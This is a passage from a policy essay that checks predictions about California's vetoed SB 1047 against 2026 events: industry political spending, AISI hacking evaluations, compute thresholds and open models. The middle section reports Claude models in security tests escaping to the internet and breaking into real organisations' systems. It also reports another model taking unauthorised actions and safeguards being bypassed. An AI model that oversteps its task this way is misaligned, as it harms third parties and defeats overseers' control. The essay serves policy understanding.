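If companies had expected governors to keep vetoing these bills, they would have had less reason to spend so much on electing friendlier politicians. The spending therefore fits better with the view that the veto was a narrow escape. The veto also depended on Newsom's judgment, and he could not run again in 2026, so the next governor might sign a similar bill.

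Political money can influence legislators without changing any election. Catherine Bracy, whose group TechEquity wants more AI regulation, told CalMatters that legislators "see that war chest" and worry that a company will use it against them next. If she is right, some bills would never be introduced, and those are very hard to count. But the money did not stop every bill, since Hochul signed the RAISE Act and Illinois adopted compulsory audits after Leading the Future had started raising money.

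### Wiener and Bores run for Congress

Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, both ran for the US House of Representatives in 2026, Wiener for Nancy Pelosi's seat in San Francisco and Bores for a seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future chose Bores as its first target in November 2025, a month before Hochul signed his bill. That made his campaign something of a public test of whether a legislator could write an AI safety law and withstand the industry's opposition.

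Wiener's and Bores's races were poor tests of each side's political strength, whichever way the voters decided. Both districts are overwhelmingly Democratic, so the serious competition was between Democrats, who had to distinguish themselves on many issues besides AI. Wiener was better known in San Francisco for his housing laws than for SB 1047. Attacks from a super PAC can also help a candidate. Bores could tell Democratic voters that rich technology investors were trying to stop him, and use that to attract money and attention that an ordinary state legislator would struggle to get.

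Crediting a win or a loss to AI spending requires knowing how voters leaned before the advertisements and how similar voters who never saw them behaved. Neither the amount spent nor the content of the advertisements shows this. A super PAC funded by AI companies can attack a candidate over immigration or crime if that works better, so a voter could turn against Bores, as the donors hoped, without having any opinion about AI safety.

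## How the two sides' predictions have held up

By December 2026, several of the forecasts both sides made in 2024 can be checked. Forecasts about AI itself did not depend on whether Newsom signed the bill. Most forecasts about what SB 1047 would do to California cannot be tested, because the bill never took effect. The nearest substitute is SB 53, a milder law in force since January 2026. Even if SB 53 has done no damage, SB 1047 might have done some.

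### Serious misuse within one to three years

Anthropic, which never quite supported the bill, made the most precise forecast. In its letter to Newsom of 21 August 2024, it said its work with outside experts pointed to a potential for serious misuse of AI in biology and hacking in perhaps one to three years, or between August 2025 and August 2027 (Anthropic, 2024). In July it had written that existing systems were mostly not yet capable of catastrophic harm. Bengio and colleagues had warned of severe risks from "the next generation of AI". These forecasts were about what people would be able to do with models, which is a much weaker claim than that somebody would actually cause a disaster by 2027.

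The best evidence on hacking comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models' hacking abilities in simulated company networks. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to take over a small, weakly defended network from start to finish. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the attack's 32 steps.

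AISI then spent five months building a much harder network called Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and that its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

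The test overstates the danger in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Irregular, a security company that tests models on real software and hardware, found a smaller improvement in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the challenges rated "hard", compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top "elite" class.

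The safeguards are less reassuring if people can get around them. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, reportedly because Amazon had bypassed the model's safeguards and used it to search for security flaws. Anthropic could not tell citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended the model for everyone. The government lifted the ban once the problem was fixed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

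Anthropic's forecast about hacking ability was right. The April result came about 20 months after its letter, and the December result 27 months after. OpenAI now rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking, the top level on its scale, which it reserves for models that can, without human help, break into many well-defended critical systems or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. LeCun's complaint that the bill's supporters overestimated what AI would soon be able to do has not held up on hacking.

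### When tests reached real companies

Midha thought it highly unlikely that a model would go rogue and produce weapons of mass destruction, and none has. But in 2026 models broke into the systems of real organisations that nobody had told them to attack.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three such incidents, or about one in 47,000. In each, the company had asked a Claude model to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The model instead reached the internet from a test environment run by Irregular and got into the working systems of an outside organisation. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident.

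In September Anthropic published an assessment of why this happened. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access, so the incidents were partly a human mistake. Anthropic still judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued the task recklessly. It found no evidence that the models had tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic also signed an agreement for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently, with access to transcripts and employees.

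LeCun blamed leaky test environments for incidents like these. That explanation fits Anthropic's four cases fairly well, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case that it does not fit. AISI had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model used it to take a series of unauthorised actions.

Models from Google, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of exceptional skill, but better evidence for one of the bill's less popular assumptions, that a model might do something criminal without anybody intending it. None of the published accounts describes damage anywhere near $500 million.

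### Harm so far

Criminals use AI models. One Anthropic report on misuse of generally available models covered 13,873 observations of malicious activity. But that figure doesn't measure the number of victims, and it is harder to say whether AI has made the world's computers less safe overall.

Security flaws that attackers could exploit have become easier to find. In June 2026, major organisations published around 1,550 serious flaws, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI (2026), a research institute that tracks AI progress. Some of this increase is good news, because Anthropic and OpenAI had started programmes to find and fix flaws before attackers could exploit them.

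Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that, as late as 3 November, experts had not seen exploitation rise as fast as the number of flaws. Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both statements can be true if attackers were partly using AI for work they used to do by hand. The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that the tools did not give attackers abilities they would normally lack. AI had instead changed the speed, scale and cost of attacks, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

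Epoch AI's *Data Insights* includes polls of American adults in June and September 2026 that found no detectable increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. But polls of individuals would probably miss an attack on a power company's network unless it caused a blackout.

Epoch AI reports an argument from some sceptics that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, yet its release caused no catastrophe. This is a reasonable point against the most alarming predictions, but it is weaker against SB 1047, because companies released these models with safeguards and software makers were patching at record speed. The record supports requiring such precautions only if they are the reason little has gone wrong, and no experiment has tested whether they are or whether the danger was never very great.

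At least in hacking, then, AI has gained the abilities that supporters predicted but has not caused the catastrophe they predicted. The NCSC expects worse. According to the title of its *Cyber chief* (2026), published in November, the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. That period ends more than a year after Anthropic's.

The record on biology is much thinner. AISI has tested more than 30 advanced systems, and its research covers chemistry and biology as well as hacking. Tests on a simulated network show clearly whether a model can break in. Biology tests are rarely as clear, because a model that answers a virology question well may still be little use to somebody who has to grow the virus in a laboratory. In 2026 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, examined GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It found that the model's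 safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models used for comparison. The finding does not show whether the answers would help anyone make a weapon. No biological attack is known to have depended on an AI model. Anthropic's forecast for biology is best left unscored until the period it covers ends in August 2027.

Anthropic's August letter also said that best practices in AI safety might be well enough established in two to three years for the state to prescribe specific precautions. That forecast now looks optimistic. AISI spent five months building a test that proved too easy for the first strong models it was used on, and in California, trade groups were still describing the AI auditing profession as virtually non-existent. So far, Anthropic has been right to doubt that Congress would act in time.

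### Who crossed the thresholds

Several opponents predicted that SB 1047's thresholds would soon apply to startups. Midha expected the threshold of 10^26 operations to cover many more models before long, and a16z claimed in August 2024 that at least three models had already passed it.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok 3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, as the first model to cross SB 1047's compute threshold. Epoch AI had earlier projected that the largest models would cross it in 2024 if training runs kept growing fourfold a year, so even neutral forecasters expected the crossing slightly too soon. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in 2026 was Grok 4's. The table compares Grok 3 and Grok 4 with some of the largest models below the threshold.

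| Model | Developer | Estimated training operations | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | About 5 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | Probably |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10^25 | Probably not |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | No |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | 2.1 × 10^25 | No |
| Inflection-2 | Inflection | 1.0 × 10^25 | No |

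All the estimates except Grok 4's come from a list of 33 large models that Epoch AI compiled in mid-2025. Developers often keep these numbers secret, and Epoch could not estimate eight of the 33. Those eight all came from OpenAI or Google, so they do not support the claim about startups. Models from the younger and smaller companies on the list, such as Mistral and Inflection, were estimated at about a fifth of the threshold or less.

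The count has surely grown since then. Epoch expected around 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario, 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by 2030. If that happens, the opponents will have been right about the computing threshold, though they made the case too early.

But the bill's separate $100 million cost test would have excluded more of these models as computing got cheaper. At the bill's implied price of $100 million for 10^26 operations, Grok 3 would have cost $460 million, so it would still have been covered if the price had fallen by three-quarters. A fall of a little over a third would have excluded Claude Opus 4. There is no good public count of models that cost more than $100 million at cloud prices, which the bill used. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* comes closest. It charts Epoch's estimates of hardware and energy costs and puts the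 most expensive training runs in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

Whether any startup was covered therefore depends on whether companies like Anthropic count as startups. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch. On the evidence so far, a16z was wrong, and Anthropic was right that the thresholds would largely exempt smaller companies.

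### Leaving California

OpenAI, a16z and several trade associations warned that SB 1047 would drive AI companies out of California. That prediction can no longer be tested, but SB 53 offers a weak test of the claim that any law on catastrophic risk would drive them out. There are no known reports of a leading developer leaving because of it.

The only possible example of an AI company leaving California over AI regulation is xAI, which became part of Texas-based SpaceX in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect. But Musk had announced SpaceX's move to Texas in July 2024, blaming a California law on gender identity in schools, and he endorsed SB 1047 the following month.

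Eleven months is a short time in which to move a company, and companies may have stayed because SB 53, like SB 1047, applies regardless of where a developer has its offices. Lawmakers also tried to spare small companies. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a revenue test to SB 53 in 2025, citing the burden on smaller startups. SB 1047's outside audits and liability for catastrophes might have had a different effect on where young companies set up, but SB 53 provides no evidence about the effect of either.

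### Open models, many of them Chinese

LeCun and Howard feared that SB 1047 would put an end to the best open models. The largest open model on Epoch's mid-2025 list, Llama 3.1, was well under half the bill's computing threshold. SB 1047 would therefore probably have placed no duties on the makers of open models already released during its first year or so in effect. It could still have discouraged a company that was planning a bigger one.

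Developers have continued to release open-weight models since SB 53 took effect. Cisco, a California company, released a family of them that look for security flaws in code, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. This is weak evidence at best, since SB 53 does not forbid releases.

The strongest open models now come from China. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the best hacking abilities of any open-weight model when Z.ai released it, and by October 2026 its successor, GLM-5.3, led Epoch's ranking of open models for hacking. A growing number of American companies use Chinese open models. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb and DoorDash among the users and called the trend a security risk. They found that companies liked the models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and good at the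 work. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

Howard predicted in 2024 that restricting Californian developers would leave Americans dependent on Chinese models. Much of that dependence developed even though the governor vetoed the restrictions. SB 1047 might have made it worse, so Howard may have been partly right. But his opponents can fairly say that price and quality seem to have mattered more than California law.

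Supporters of the bill, for their part, worried that nobody can monitor or recall open models. The NCSC's November warning partly supports this concern. The agency attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to freely available hacking software combined with either "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to closed ones.

### Newsom's small models

Newsom also wrote in his veto message that smaller, specialised models might become as dangerous as the ones SB 1047 covered, or more so.

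Size has turned out to be a fairly poor guide to general ability. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score. The original GPT-4 scores about 126, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scores 153.1. Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model released a month later, scores 152.9, which is well within the margin of error of Pro's score. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* makes a similar point about very large models. Developers had put a lot of their computing into experiments on better training methods, and Grok 4, despite its enormous training run, was not markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5.

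A general score is not a measure of danger, however, and in hacking the most capable systems have kept a clear lead at any given date. CAISI found GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. Open-weight models are an imperfect stand-in for small ones, since some are very large, but they are the cheaper models that researchers have compared most carefully with the frontier. Estimates of how far behind they are differ a little:

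- In July 2026 AISI put the delay in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in its 2025 tests.
- In October Epoch put it at six to seven months.
- For ability in general, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives four months, slightly more than in October 2025.

AISI warned that the time open models have taken to catch up in the past may not predict how soon they will match the recent jumps in hacking ability. If the delay stays the same, a model about as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra should be free to download by the summer of 2027, and anyone who downloads it will be able to remove its safeguards.

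Newsom was wrong if he meant that small general-purpose models would be as dangerous as the largest ones at the same time, but closer to right if he meant that they would soon catch up. Under a law like SB 1047, testing only the most expensive models would have caught most new abilities where they first appeared and given defenders some months to prepare, but it would not have kept those abilities out of cheaper models afterwards.

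His point about specialised models remains untested. Epoch searched for biology models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold, and found none. A smaller model could still be dangerous, but neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 would have required anyone to check.
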